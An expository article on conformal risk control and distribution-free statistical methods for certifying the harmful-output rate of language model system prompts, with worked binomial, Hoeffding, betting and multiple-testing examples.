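# Conformal risk control and distribution-free guarantees for language model prompts

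## What does it mean to certify a system prompt?

Distribution-free risk control is a group of statistical methods for bounding how often a deployed system goes wrong. An evaluator runs the system on a sample of inputs, grades the results, and uses the grades to compute an upper limit on the error rate over all future use. "Distribution-free" means that the limit holds whatever the data look like, provided the sampling was sound. Statisticians developed these methods largely on problems such as image classification and medical scans. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language models and, since 2023, to the prompts that steer those models.

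A company that builds a product on a language model usually places a standing instruction, called the system prompt or just the prompt, before everything a user types. The prompt may tell the model to act as a bank's customer assistant and to refuse certain requests. The person or company that writes the prompt and deploys the model is the operator, and what a user sends is a query.

Suppose an operator has drafted a prompt for a chatbot and must decide whether to use it. She draws 1,000 queries at random from her users' traffic and runs the model on each one with the prompt. A judge, which may be a person or a classifier (a second model that scores text), then gives each output a loss between 0 and 1, where higher is worse. The simplest loss for harm is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The 1,000 queries and their graded outputs form her calibration set, whose size is n.

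A loss is defined for a single output. The operator cares about the risk, which summarises the loss over all traffic, including future queries. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) stress this distinction in *Prompt Risk Control* because the summary need not be the mean. It could be a high quantile, such as the loss that 92.5% of outputs stay under. When the loss is 0 or 1 and the summary is the mean, the risk is the harmful-output rate. The operator never observes this rate because she has only a sample.

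She also has to choose two numbers. The risk limit, α, is the highest risk she will accept, say 2%. The failure probability, δ, is the highest chance she will accept, say 5%, of certifying something false because her calibration set happened to be lucky.

### Why a low average is not enough

The judge marks 15 of the 1,000 outputs as harmful. That rate, 1.5%, is under the limit, but this isn't enough to certify the prompt, because a prompt with a true rate of 2% would produce 15 or fewer harmful outputs in about 15% of samples of this size. For the same reason, "deploy if the sample average is below the limit" is a poor rule. It would pass a prompt just over the limit nearly half the time.

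If the judge had found 12 harmful outputs, the operator could certify the prompt. A prompt with a true harm rate of 2% would produce 12 or fewer in just under 4% of samples, which is below her δ of 5%. Twelve is the most she can find and still certify. With 15 she can't certify the prompt; it may still be within the limit, but 1,000 outputs are too few to show that it is.

Averages are subject to sampling luck, and Zollo and colleagues stress that they also carry no information about spread. A prompt with a good mean toxicity score may still give some users very toxic answers. In their example, an organisation wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of its chatbot's outputs score below 0.05 for toxicity. This requires a bound on a quantile rather than on the mean.

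With a certificate, an operator can say, "On the traffic we sampled from, this prompt leads to harmful output on at most 2% of queries. We reached that conclusion by a procedure that wrongly certifies a prompt at most 5% of the time." The 5% describes the procedure over repeated draws of the calibration set. The prompt's true rate is fixed and either within the 2% limit or not, and the operator can't tell from her own sample whether it led to a wrong certification.

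Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, have the user choose α and δ in advance. Fixing δ first matters because an operator who finds 15 harmful outputs and then relaxes δ from 5% to 20% to get her certificate was using a 20% procedure from the start.

The certificate gives no assurance about any one answer. At 50,000 queries a day, a 2% rate still allows 1,000 harmful outputs daily, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be. Zollo and colleagues warn that the certificate also does not protect individual users. Users who send 1% of the traffic could receive harmful output every time, and the overall rate could still be below 2%. "Harmful" here means whatever the judge marked as harmful. The certificate covers a prompt together with a model and its settings, so it no longer applies if the provider changes the model without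 notice or the operator deploys it at a different temperature (the setting that controls how random the outputs are).

### Shuffling and ranks

These guarantees depend on how the operator drew her sample. The standard assumption is independent sampling from one distribution, which means she picks every query from the same traffic and no pick affects another. Some results need only a weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the data doesn't change their joint distribution.

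*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a small example with two values, each 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, while (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two values doesn't change these probabilities, so the values are exchangeable. But they aren't independent, since after a 0 the next value is a 1 with probability 3/4. You can generate such a pair by first tossing a fair coin. If it lands heads, you shuffle two cards marked 0 and 1 and deal them both. If it lands tails, you toss two more fair coins and record the results as 0s and 1s.

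Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws can be dependent. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives a more natural example, in which the same random amount is added to each of several independent draws. A judge who is in a strict mood for a whole session would have roughly this effect on a set of scores. The scores move together, so they are dependent, but their order still carries no information. If users' queries grew nastier from week to week, however, the order would matter and exchangeability would fail.

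If nine calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score has a 1/10 chance of holding each rank from smallest to largest. This is because someone who saw the ten numbers without knowing which was new would have no reason to pick one over another. In general, with n calibration scores, the new score holds each of the n+1 ranks with probability 1/(n+1). With 1,000 calibration scores, the new one therefore falls at or below the 951st smallest of them with probability 951/1,001, just over 95%. This result does not depend on the shape of the distribution, and it is exact for any number of calibration scores.

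Ties need care, especially when every loss is 0 or 1. Kuchibhotla breaks them by adding a tiny random amount to each score. Without this step, the probability in the last example is at least 951/1,001 instead of exactly that, so ties only make the statement more conservative.

Conformal prediction applies the rank argument. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns probabilities to the possible labels of an image. The score is one minus the probability it gave to the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The user ranks the scores of about 500 calibration images to find a threshold, as above. For a new image, she keeps every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. This set contains the correct label with at least the probability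 she asked for. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but the sets are then too large to be useful.

Work on tolerance regions, which are sets that contain a stated share of a population with high probability, dates back to the 1940s. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. In 2021 Bates and colleagues extended the work on tolerance regions from simple misses to any loss that never rises as the prediction set grows. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2021) dropped that restriction on the loss by treating each candidate setting of a system as a hypothesis to test. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2022) generalised conformal prediction from bounding the chance of a miss to bounding the expected value of a loss. Prompt Risk Control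 appeared in 2023 and was published in 2024. Zollo and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had applied distribution-free methods to prompting.

### Two guarantees that are easy to confuse

These methods share a vocabulary, and several of them share authors, but they don't all prove the same kind of thing. Conformal risk control gives a guarantee of the form

E[loss on the next query] ≤ α,

where the average runs over the next query and also over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. Learn then Test and Prompt Risk Control give

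P(risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over the draw of the calibration set alone, and the risk is that of the prompt or setting which the operator ends up with.

Neither guarantee implies the other at the same α. Imagine that 100 operators each put a filter on the same chatbot's outputs, and each uses her own calibration set to decide how strict the filter should be. If 80 of them end up with a harmful-output rate of 1% and the other 20 with a rate of 6%, the average is 2%. A procedure that behaved like this in general would satisfy the first guarantee at α = 2%, even though a fifth of the operators would have three times that rate. The second guarantee with δ = 5% rules this out, because in the long run no more than five operators in 100 may exceed 2%. But it doesn't limit how high their rates can be. If all the outputs of those five were harmful and everyone else had a rate of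 2%, the average would be 6.9%, which breaks the first guarantee.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on medical images, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed. With the limit α set to 0.1 and 1,000 calibration images, the mean loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987, below the limit as it should be, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. Because the mean was so close to the limit, that spread implies that many individual splits had losses above 0.1, though part of the spread is noise from the 781 test images.

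For ordinary conformal prediction with independent data and no ties, the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a formula for this kind of spread. If the target coverage is 95%, meaning that the prediction sets should contain the right answer 95% of the time, actual coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points when n is 100 and about 0.7 points when n is 1,000. An averaged guarantee therefore allows for the lopsided group of operators, but such a group is not what usually happens.

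An operator draws one calibration set and deploys once, so the high-probability guarantee is closer to what she wants to know. However, the gap between α and the risk the method achieves shrinks like 1/√n, compared with 1/n for conformal risk control, so she needs more graded outputs or must accept a more cautious system. She also has to explain two numbers to her colleagues instead of one.

The high-probability guarantee also requires independent draws, a stronger assumption than the exchangeability that the averaged guarantee needs. Suppose 1,001 cards stand for graded outputs, with 100 of them marked harmful. The operator shuffles them and deals 1,000 as her calibration set, and the last card is the next query. She sees a harmful rate of about 10%, which is low enough to certify a limit of 15% at δ = 5%. The averaged guarantee holds because the last card is harmful in about 10% of shuffles.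 But the 1,000 dealt cards determine what the last one is. In about 10% of shuffles, the risk given her calibration set is therefore 100%, so her certificate is false about twice as often as δ allows.

The case is artificial because real traffic does not run out after one more query, but dependence within a calibration set does occur in practice. An operator who samples at random from millions of logged queries gets nearly independent draws. One who takes all 1,000 queries from the same dozen users may have far less evidence than 1,000 independent queries would provide.

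## How is the harmful-output rate of one fixed prompt bounded?

In the simplest case, an operator writes a single prompt before seeing any of the calibration outputs. If she rewords the prompt after reading them, she needs new outputs, and choosing among several prompts requires a correction. Suppose she runs the fixed prompt on 1,000 independent queries and the judge marks 10 outputs as harmful. Her upper bound on the harmful-output rate is the smallest risk limit she can certify with δ at 5%.

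Each method below tests a limit α using the probability of a result at least as good as hers if the prompt's true risk were just above α. A p-value is this probability or an upper bound on it. If the p-value is at most δ, she can certify α. She then lowers α until the p-value rises to δ. The methods differ only in how they calculate or bound the probability, but the lowest limits they certify range from 1.7% to 4.9% on the same data.

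### Hoeffding's bound and the exact binomial

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 covers any independent losses between 0 and 1. The chance that their average falls short of the true risk by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the upper bound

average loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0387, so 10 harmful outputs give a bound of about 4.9%. The square root depends only on n and δ, so an operator with 1,000 outputs can't use this bound to certify a harmful-output rate of at most 2% at this δ, even if none of the outputs is harmful.

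When every loss is 0 or 1, she can do better, because the number of harmful outputs then follows a binomial distribution exactly. If the true rate is α, the chance of seeing k or fewer harmful outputs is

P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k.

A higher true rate makes a low count less likely, so among rates of α or higher, α is the hardest to rule out. When k is 10, the smallest α for which this sum is at most 5% is about 1.7%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. The same sum gives the cut-off of 12 harmful outputs in the earlier example.

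The gap between 4.9% and 1.7% comes from variance. A loss that equals 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise has variance r(1 − r), which is largest, at 1/4, when r is one half. As Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses, so it has to allow for that largest variance. At a rate of 1%, the variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, and the sample average typically differs from the true rate by about a fifth as much. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were harmful, the two methods would give similar bounds, 53.9% and 52.6%. Hoeffding's bound is loosest when harmful outputs are rare, as they usually are.

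### Hoeffding–Bentkus

The exact binomial isn't available if the judge gives graded scores, such as a toxicity of 0.3. For these losses Bates and colleagues combined two inequalities into the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. In the form that Angelopoulos and colleagues use in Learn then Test, the p-value for an average loss R̂ below α is the smaller of

exp(−n·h(R̂, α)) and e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉),

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), e is about 2.72, and ⌈nR̂⌉ is the total loss rounded up to a whole number.

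The first expression is a sharper inequality from the same work by Hoeffding, and it accounts for how close the risk is to zero. The second comes from a result of Bentkus. Among all losses between 0 and 1 with a given mean, 0-or-1 losses are the worst case up to a factor of e, so the operator can treat her graded scores as a binomial count if she multiplies the probability by e. She can use the smaller expression without further correction because both are upper bounds on the same probability.

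With a total loss of 10 in 1,000 outputs, the first expression gives a bound of just under 2.0% and the second about 1.9%. Both are far better than 4.9% and slightly worse than the exact 1.7%. At a limit of 2%, she can certify with up to 12 harmful outputs using the exact binomial, but only 10 using Hoeffding–Bentkus. Bates and colleagues therefore advise always using the exact binomial when the loss is 0 or 1.

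### Betting against a bad prompt

The fourth method treats the calibration set as a series of bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed it for any average of bounded quantities. The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the prompt's risk is below α. Before each output she picks a stake κ, which may depend on earlier losses but not on the coming one. The output then multiplies her wealth by

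1 + κ(α − loss).

A bettor's wealth grows when the loss is below α and shrinks when the loss is above α. Her stake must be between 0 and 1/(1 − α) so that her wealth never becomes negative.

The multiplier averages 1 if the true risk is exactly α, and less than 1 if the risk is higher. In either case, no staking plan can make her wealth grow on average, so the chance that it ever grows from 1 to 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, which is 1/δ, she can certify α as an upper bound on the risk.

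With α = 2% and a constant stake of 0.5, each harmless output multiplies her wealth by 1.01 and each harmful one by 0.51. After 990 harmless and 10 harmful outputs, she has 1.01⁹⁹⁰ × 0.51¹⁰, or about 22.6, and can certify the prompt. If 11 of the 1,000 outputs were harmful, she would finish with about 11.4.

At the maximum stake for α = 2%, each harmless output divides her wealth by 0.98, and a single harmful one reduces it to zero. Her wealth reaches 20 after 149 harmless outputs in a row, the same number that the binomial calculation requires. At a stake of 0.5 she needs 302, but she keeps some of her wealth after a harmful output. The table gives the bounds for three possible calibration sets of 1,000 outputs at δ = 5%, using the wealth at the end of the sample. In the last column, the judge gave every output a score of 0.01.

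| Method | 10 harmful, 990 harmless | None harmful | Every loss 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4.9% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Exact binomial | 1.7% | 0.3% | not applicable |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 1.9% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Betting, stake 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Betting, stake 1 | 3.7% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The first and last columns have the same average loss, so Hoeffding and Hoeffding–Bentkus, which use only that average, each give the same bound for both columns. The betting bound also depends on the spread of the losses. When losses are small and steady, the operator can bet heavily without danger, and her bound falls to 1.3%.

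The bettor doesn't know the spread of the losses beforehand, so a practical staking plan estimates it as the losses come in. One such plan, from *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024), uses the stake √(2 ln(1/δ) / nσ̂²), capped at 1, where σ̂² is the variance estimated from the earlier losses. The estimate starts at 1/4, so the first stakes are cautious, and they grow if the losses vary little.

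*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's bound also corresponds to a way of betting. Each output multiplies wealth by exp(η(α − loss) − η²/8), where η acts as the stake. The subtracted term η²/8 is the right size for losses with the largest possible variance. It stays the same when harm is rare and the variance is smaller, so the operator's wealth shrinks on average even when the risk is exactly α.

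In simulations, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that their betting intervals were much narrower than those from Hoeffding's inequality, and also narrower than those from empirical Bernstein bounds, which use the sample variance. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs* describes the betting bound as typically tighter than any other with a proven finite-sample guarantee. But when harm is scored only as 0 or 1, the exact binomial bound does better, as the first column of the table shows.

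*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared bounds for language model systems that withhold an answer when a confidence score is low, on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. It covered 716 configurations, with δ at 10%. At strict risk limits, Hoeffding's bound certified 51, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. At looser limits, Hoeffding's bound could certify more than empirical Bernstein. The study measured errors of accuracy, not harm, and it left out the exact binomial, which could have been used for question answering and classification because those losses were all 0 or 1. The results are therefore stronger evidence that ignoring variance can lose certifications than that betting is the best choice.

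### E-values

The operator's final wealth is an e-value, a non-negative number computed from the data whose average is at most 1 if the risk exceeds α. A large e-value is evidence that the prompt is within the limit. Under that condition, this average limits the chance that an e-value reaches 1/δ to at most δ, so one divided by an e-value is always a valid p-value, though one divided by a p-value is generally not an e-value.

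E-values from independent data can be combined by multiplying them. In Farzaneh and Simeone's example, two laboratories test the same hypothesis on independent data and get e-values of 7.3 and 8.7. Neither reaches the threshold of 20, but their product, about 63.5, does. An operator with two independent calibration sets for the same prompt could combine her e-values this way, but not her p-values, because the product of two p-values is not a valid p-value.

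The betting test is also anytime-valid, which means the operator may check her wealth after every output and stop when she likes. The binomial bound requires her to fix the sample size before sampling. If she recalculates an ordinary p-value after each output and stops at the first one below 5%, she will certify bad prompts far more than 5% of the time.

E-values also let her choose δ after seeing the data. With a final wealth of 11.4, she can't certify at 5%, but she can report a level of 1/11.4, or 8.8%. This guarantee is weaker than the usual one. Farzaneh and Simeone explain that the ratio of her actual chance of error to the level she reports is at most 1 on average over all the levels she might have reported, but it can be higher for a particular level.

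These conveniences loosen the bound, which in the first column of the table rises from 1.7% to 2.0% or more. An operator with a yes-or-no judge and a fixed sample of queries has little reason to accept a looser bound.

### A test on code generation

In 2023, Zollo and colleagues tried two of these bounds on a single prompt. They ran CodeLlama-7b, a small open model for writing code, on MBPP, a collection of short programming problems. The prompt told the model to write code that generates the specified output. For each problem, the model produced 10 programs. The loss was 0 if at least one of them passed all the tests and 1 if none did, a measure known as pass@10.

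Zollo and colleagues ran 100 trials, each with 500 randomly chosen problems and δ = 5%, and compared the bounds with the average loss on the remaining problems. They did this with the prompt alone and again with three worked examples added. In both settings, Hoeffding–Bentkus gave a tighter bound than Hoeffding and stayed close to the average loss. They describe such a bound as free because an operator who has already benchmarked her prompt needs no further data to compute it.

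The experiment is weak evidence of how large the gain would be for harm, because a small model fails at programming much more often than most chatbots produce harmful output. With 500 problems, Hoeffding's margin is always 5.5 percentage points. The Hoeffding–Bentkus margin would be about 4.5 points at an illustrative failure rate of 30%, and below 2 points at 1%. The pass@10 loss is also 0 or 1, so the exact binomial bound would have been tighter still.

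### What counts as one observation

In that experiment, the ten programs for each problem produced a single loss. This is the right way to count, because an operator who generates several outputs for each query and treats them all as independent can get a badly wrong bound.

Suppose 1% of queries always lead to harmful output under her prompt and the other 99% never do. She draws 100 queries and generates 10 outputs for each. She has a 37% chance of drawing none of the bad queries and seeing 1,000 harmless outputs. If she then enters n = 1,000 into the binomial formula, she gets a bound of 0.3%, although the true rate is 1%. Her procedure fails at least 37% of the time instead of 5%.

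She should average the ten losses for each query and set n to 100. Because the averages can lie between 0 and 1, she needs Hoeffding–Bentkus or the betting bound, and if none of the outputs is harmful, the bound is now about 3%. Repeated outputs help somewhat when the model's answers to the same query vary, since averaging reduces the variance, which can tighten the betting bound. But if she can generate and grade 1,000 outputs and has enough queries, she will usually learn more from 1,000 different queries with one output each.

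Zollo and colleagues assume that the calibration outputs are generated at the same temperature as in deployment. Suppose that at the product's temperature, a query leads to a refusal 95% of the time and a harmful answer 5% of the time. At temperature zero the model gives its most likely answer each time, which could well be the refusal. A calibration set generated at zero would then record no harm for that query, however many times the query was run. If the product uses several temperatures, the calibration set has to use them in the same proportions.

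### Rare and severe harms

If none of n outputs is harmful, the binomial sum has only one term, (1 − α)ⁿ. The operator can certify α when this is at most δ, which for δ = 5% gives a bound of roughly 3/n, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. The sample sizes follow directly:

| Limit to certify | Harmless outputs needed, with none harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
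| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

With Hoeffding's bound, the second row would require about 150 million outputs.

No other formula can reduce the numbers in the table. Any procedure that certifies a prompt after n harmless outputs will also certify a prompt whose harmful-output rate is just above α if that prompt happens to produce n harmless outputs. This happens with probability close to (1 − α)ⁿ, so the procedure's guarantee holds only if (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ.

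Testing 30,000 outputs is likely to be enough only if the prompt is much safer than the limit of 1 in 10,000. A prompt with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has a 22% chance of producing 30,000 outputs without harm. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. To allow for one harmful output, the operator would need about 47,400 outputs, and she must choose that number before she starts. If she stops at 30,000 when no output is harmful and otherwise continues to 47,400, she has two chances to pass and her error rate exceeds 5%. Betting allows her to continue after seeing the results, but it requires more outputs. With a stake of 0.5, she needs about 60,000 harmless outputs to certify a rate of 1 in 10,000, and each harmful output adds about 14,000 more.

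For an embarrassing or rude reply, a limit of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 may be good enough, and grading enough samples to certify it is practical. Severe harms, such as usable instructions for a weapon, need lower limits, and grading enough samples for those is usually impractical. At 50,000 queries a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means five harmful answers a day, and a rate of 1 in a million still means one every 20 days. Certifying the lower rate would require grading as many outputs as the product generates in two months. A person who spent one minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A classifier would be faster, but at these rates its mistakes could easily outnumber the harmful outputs.

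The operator can use a smaller sample if she assumes more. Suppose that 1 query in 1,000 concerns weapons and that no other query could lead to weapon instructions. If about 3,000 randomly drawn weapons queries all produced harmless outputs, she could certify a harmful-output rate of at most 1 in 1,000 among weapons queries, and so at most 1 in a million overall. The overall bound holds only if she is right about the other 999 queries, and the calibration set contains no evidence on that. She also needs a reliable estimate of the share of queries that concern weapons.

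The same arithmetic can put a bound on a harmful-output rate reported without one. Zollo and colleagues observe that people usually choose prompts by their average result on a validation set. An average of 0.1% could mean 1 harmful output in 1,000, for which the exact upper bound at δ = 5% is about 0.47%, or 100 in 100,000, for which it is about 0.12%. Anyone can compute the bound if the developer reports the number of harmful outputs and the number of queries, and drew the queries independently from the traffic in question.

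## How can an operator choose among several prompts and keep the guarantee?

Operators usually write more than one prompt. Suppose an operator has a language model generate 200 drafts, each with a true harmful-output rate of 3%. She runs each draft on 500 queries and picks the one with the fewest harmful outputs. A draft produces 15 harmful outputs on average. But if the drafts' results are independent, the one she picks will most likely have produced only five or six, because among 200 drafts a few will do much better than average by chance.

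If she treats the winner as the only prompt she tested, the exact binomial method gives her a false upper bound, 2.1% for five harmful outputs or 2.4% for six. The chance of a false bound is about 3.5% for one draft picked in advance, which is within her δ of 5%, but above 99.9% for the best of the 200.

The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of prompts. With δ at 5% and 200 prompts, she computes each bound at 0.025%, and six harmful outputs now give an upper bound of about 4%. This bound is valid, but it is too high to be useful if her limit is 2.5%.

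Real drafts are usually tested on the same 500 queries, so their results are not independent. A difficult query may cause many drafts to fail at once, and luck then plays a smaller part in which draft wins. If all 200 drafts behaved identically, choosing among them would not weaken the guarantee. The operator can't easily tell how dependent the results are, so she needs a correction that works for any kind of dependence, such as Bonferroni.

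### Learn then Test

In Learn then Test, Angelopoulos and colleagues turned this repair into a general procedure. They developed it for tasks such as choosing an image classifier's threshold, but it needs only a loss for each candidate on each query, so the candidates can also be prompts.

For each candidate prompt, the operator hopes to reject the null hypothesis that the prompt's risk exceeds α. She computes a p-value for each hypothesis from the calibration set, using any of the methods for a single prompt. She then applies a correction for multiple tests, and the prompts whose hypotheses she can still reject form the certified set. She may deploy any prompt in that set.

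The correction has to control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance that the certified set contains any bad prompt, meaning one whose risk exceeds α. With m candidates, Bonferroni certifies a prompt only if its p-value is at most δ/m, so each bad prompt passes with probability at most δ/m. There are at most m bad prompts, so the chance that any of them passes is at most m × δ/m = δ. Adding the probabilities requires no assumption about how the prompts' results are related.

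Suppose an operator has written five prompts in order from the strictest, A, to the most permissive, E. She tests them on the same 1,000 queries with α = 2% and δ = 5%, so the Bonferroni threshold is 1%.

| Prompt | Harmful outputs in 1,000 | p-value | Certified with Bonferroni? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.006% | yes |
| B | 8 | 0.19% | yes |
| C | 9 | 0.47% | yes |
| D | 11 | 2.0% | no |
| E | 16 | 22% | no |

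Prompt D would have passed if she had tested it alone. It fails here because she gave herself five chances to be lucky.

Farzaneh and Simeone compared Learn then Test with ordinary tuning, which picks the setting with the lowest observed error. They used an image classifier with 12 possible settings, an error limit of 20% and δ also at 20%. Over 100 random splits of the data, ordinary tuning broke the limit 53% of the time and Learn then Test 3%. Their version of Learn then Test deploys the certified setting with the lowest observed error, which is the same setting ordinary tuning picks whenever anything is certified. The whole gap must therefore come from splits in which Learn then Test certified nothing.

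They also tabulate one split, with 10,000 calibration images, in which the best setting had an error of 16.1% and both rules would have chosen it. A failure rate of 53% is hard to explain with samples of that size, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as an estimate of how often it occurs.

### What more candidates cost

Bonferroni sounds expensive, but the price rises slowly. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin that the operator adds to the average loss becomes

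√(ln(m/δ) / 2n).

The number of queries needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate prompts. To keep the same margin at δ = 5%, she needs about 2.8 times as many queries for 200 prompts as for one. Each tenfold increase in prompts adds about 77% of the queries that a single prompt needs. The exact binomial method behaves similarly, as the table shows for a limit of 2%.

| Prompts tested | δ for each prompt | Most harmful outputs allowed in 1,000 | Queries needed if no output is harmful |
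|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12 | 149 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | 263 |
| 200 | 0.025% | 6 | 411 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4 | 491 |

As the operator adds prompts, the number of graded outputs grows faster than the number of queries, because she has to run every prompt on every query and have the judge grade each output. Testing 200 prompts on 411 queries means grading 82,200 outputs. A classifier can grade that many at little cost, but human judges probably can't.

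The operator can use fewer queries by dropping poor drafts early. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an adaptive form of Learn then Test that uses the betting method. The operator keeps a separate wealth for each draft, spends her next queries on the drafts that are doing well, and certifies a draft when its wealth reaches m/δ, which is 4,000 for 200 drafts. With a limit of 2% and a stake of 0.5, a draft needs 834 harmless outputs in a row to be certified, compared with 302 if it were the only one. She saves queries on the drafts she abandons after a few dozen outputs, but she still has to count them in m because each could have been certified.

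She doesn't need to correct for drafts that she discards using other data. She could give each of the 200 drafts 500 queries, pick the winner, and then test it alone on 500 fresh queries with the full δ of 5%. In the opening example, the winner did well only by chance, so it would produce about 15 harmful outputs on the fresh queries, like any other draft. At a limit of 2%, this plan allows four harmful outputs in the fresh 500, or 0.8%. Testing all 200 drafts on 1,000 queries with Bonferroni allows six, or 0.6%, and requires nearly twice as many graded outputs. The drawback of splitting is that if the winner fails on the fresh queries, she can't test the runner-up on the same 500 unless she planned for that in advance.

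### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo and colleagues brought Learn then Test to prompts and extended it to risks other than the mean. The operator supplies a list of candidate prompts, a loss, a way of summarising the loss, α and δ. Their algorithm computes an upper bound on each prompt's risk and returns the prompts whose bound is below α. They call the returned set P̂ a risk-controlling prompt set if

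P(risk of p ≤ α for every prompt p in P̂) ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee covers all the returned prompts at once, which is a stronger claim than 95% confidence in each of them separately.

The correction that makes this true is easy to miss. The main description of the algorithm calls for a high-probability bound on each prompt but doesn't mention dividing δ. Someone who followed it literally, with every bound at 5%, would repeat the failure of the 200 drafts. Zollo and colleagues do call for a Bonferroni correction later, when they discuss bounding several losses, and they count each pair of a prompt and a loss as one test. In their appendix on changes in traffic, they also derive a bound for one fixed prompt, then cover a set of prompts with a union bound, which adds up probabilities in the same way.

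In one of the paper's examples, an organisation combines five instructions with five sample dialogues to get 25 candidate prompts. With δ = 5%, it should compute each prompt's bound at 5%/25 = 0.2%. If it also wants to bound a second loss, such as factual error, there are 50 tests and each gets 0.1%. It can use several summaries of the same loss without dividing δ further if it derives them all from a single bound on the loss's quantiles.

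The operator may rank the certified prompts by helpfulness and deploy the best one, using the same queries to compute the helpfulness scores. Zollo and colleagues do this in their chatbot experiment, with 20 candidate prompts. The correction already accounts for choosing among the prompts, so this doesn't repeat the mistake made with the 200 drafts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt in the set is within the limit, so whichever one she picks will be too, whether she chooses the most helpful, the one with the fewest harmful outputs or her favourite.

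The guarantee doesn't cover the helpfulness score, and the winner's score tends to be too high for the same reason that the best draft's harm count was too low. If the operator wants to quote a figure for helpfulness, she should measure it on new queries. As with a single prompt, she must also fix her list of candidates before seeing the calibration results.

### Testing in a fixed order

Bonferroni treats all the candidates alike. An operator who has some idea which prompts are safer can do better with fixed-sequence testing. She puts the prompts in order before looking at the calibration data, starting with the one most likely to pass. She tests the first at the full δ of 5%. If it passes, she tests the second at 5% as well, and so on. She stops at the first failure and certifies only the prompts before it.

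Testing many prompts at 5% each keeps the overall error rate at or below 5% because the procedure stops at the first prompt that fails. It can certify a prompt whose risk exceeds α only if the first such prompt in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The five prompts above have a natural order, from strict to permissive. Testing in that order at 5%, the operator certifies A, B, C and D, and stops at E. This adds D, which may well be more helpful than the others because it refuses less. If she had begun with E, she would have certified nothing. The guarantee holds for any order, but a poor one can waste the whole calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest hedging by starting at several places in the order and dividing δ by the number of starting points.

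They also describe a more flexible method called sequential graphical testing. Each prompt starts with a share of δ, and when a prompt passes, its share goes to other prompts according to rules the operator fixed in advance. Suppose she gives each of the five prompts 1% and splits the share of every certified prompt equally among those not yet certified. After A, B and C have passed, D and E have 2.5% each. D's p-value is 2.0%, so D passes too. E then has the full 5% but still fails. This equal split is called Holm's procedure. It doesn't require the operator to order the prompts, and it certifies everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so an operator with no idea which prompts are safer has little reason to use plain Bonferroni.

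### Pareto testing

Often the operator has no order in mind for testing the prompts but has data to spare. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses part of the calibration set to find an order and the rest to run the tests.

The operator uses the first part of the data to estimate everything she cares about for each candidate, such as its harmful-output rate, helpfulness and length. She drops any candidate that is worse than another in every respect, because she would never deploy a prompt that is more harmful, less helpful and longer than an alternative. The remaining candidates form the Pareto frontier, along which she can improve one quality only by giving up some of another. She computes a p-value for each of these on the first part and sorts them from smallest to largest. Then she runs fixed-sequence testing in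 that order on the second part. Because the order comes from separate data, the argument for fixed sequences applies unchanged.

Fixed-sequence testing has no penalty for the number of candidates, but the operator still benefits from dropping prompts she would never deploy. Even a good prompt can fail by chance, and one failure ends the procedure, so each extra prompt adds a chance of stopping early. If each of ten good prompts had an independent 90% chance of passing, she would certify the tenth only 35% of the time. The useful prompts also tend to come late in the order, since the safest prompts come first and are often the longest or the least helpful.

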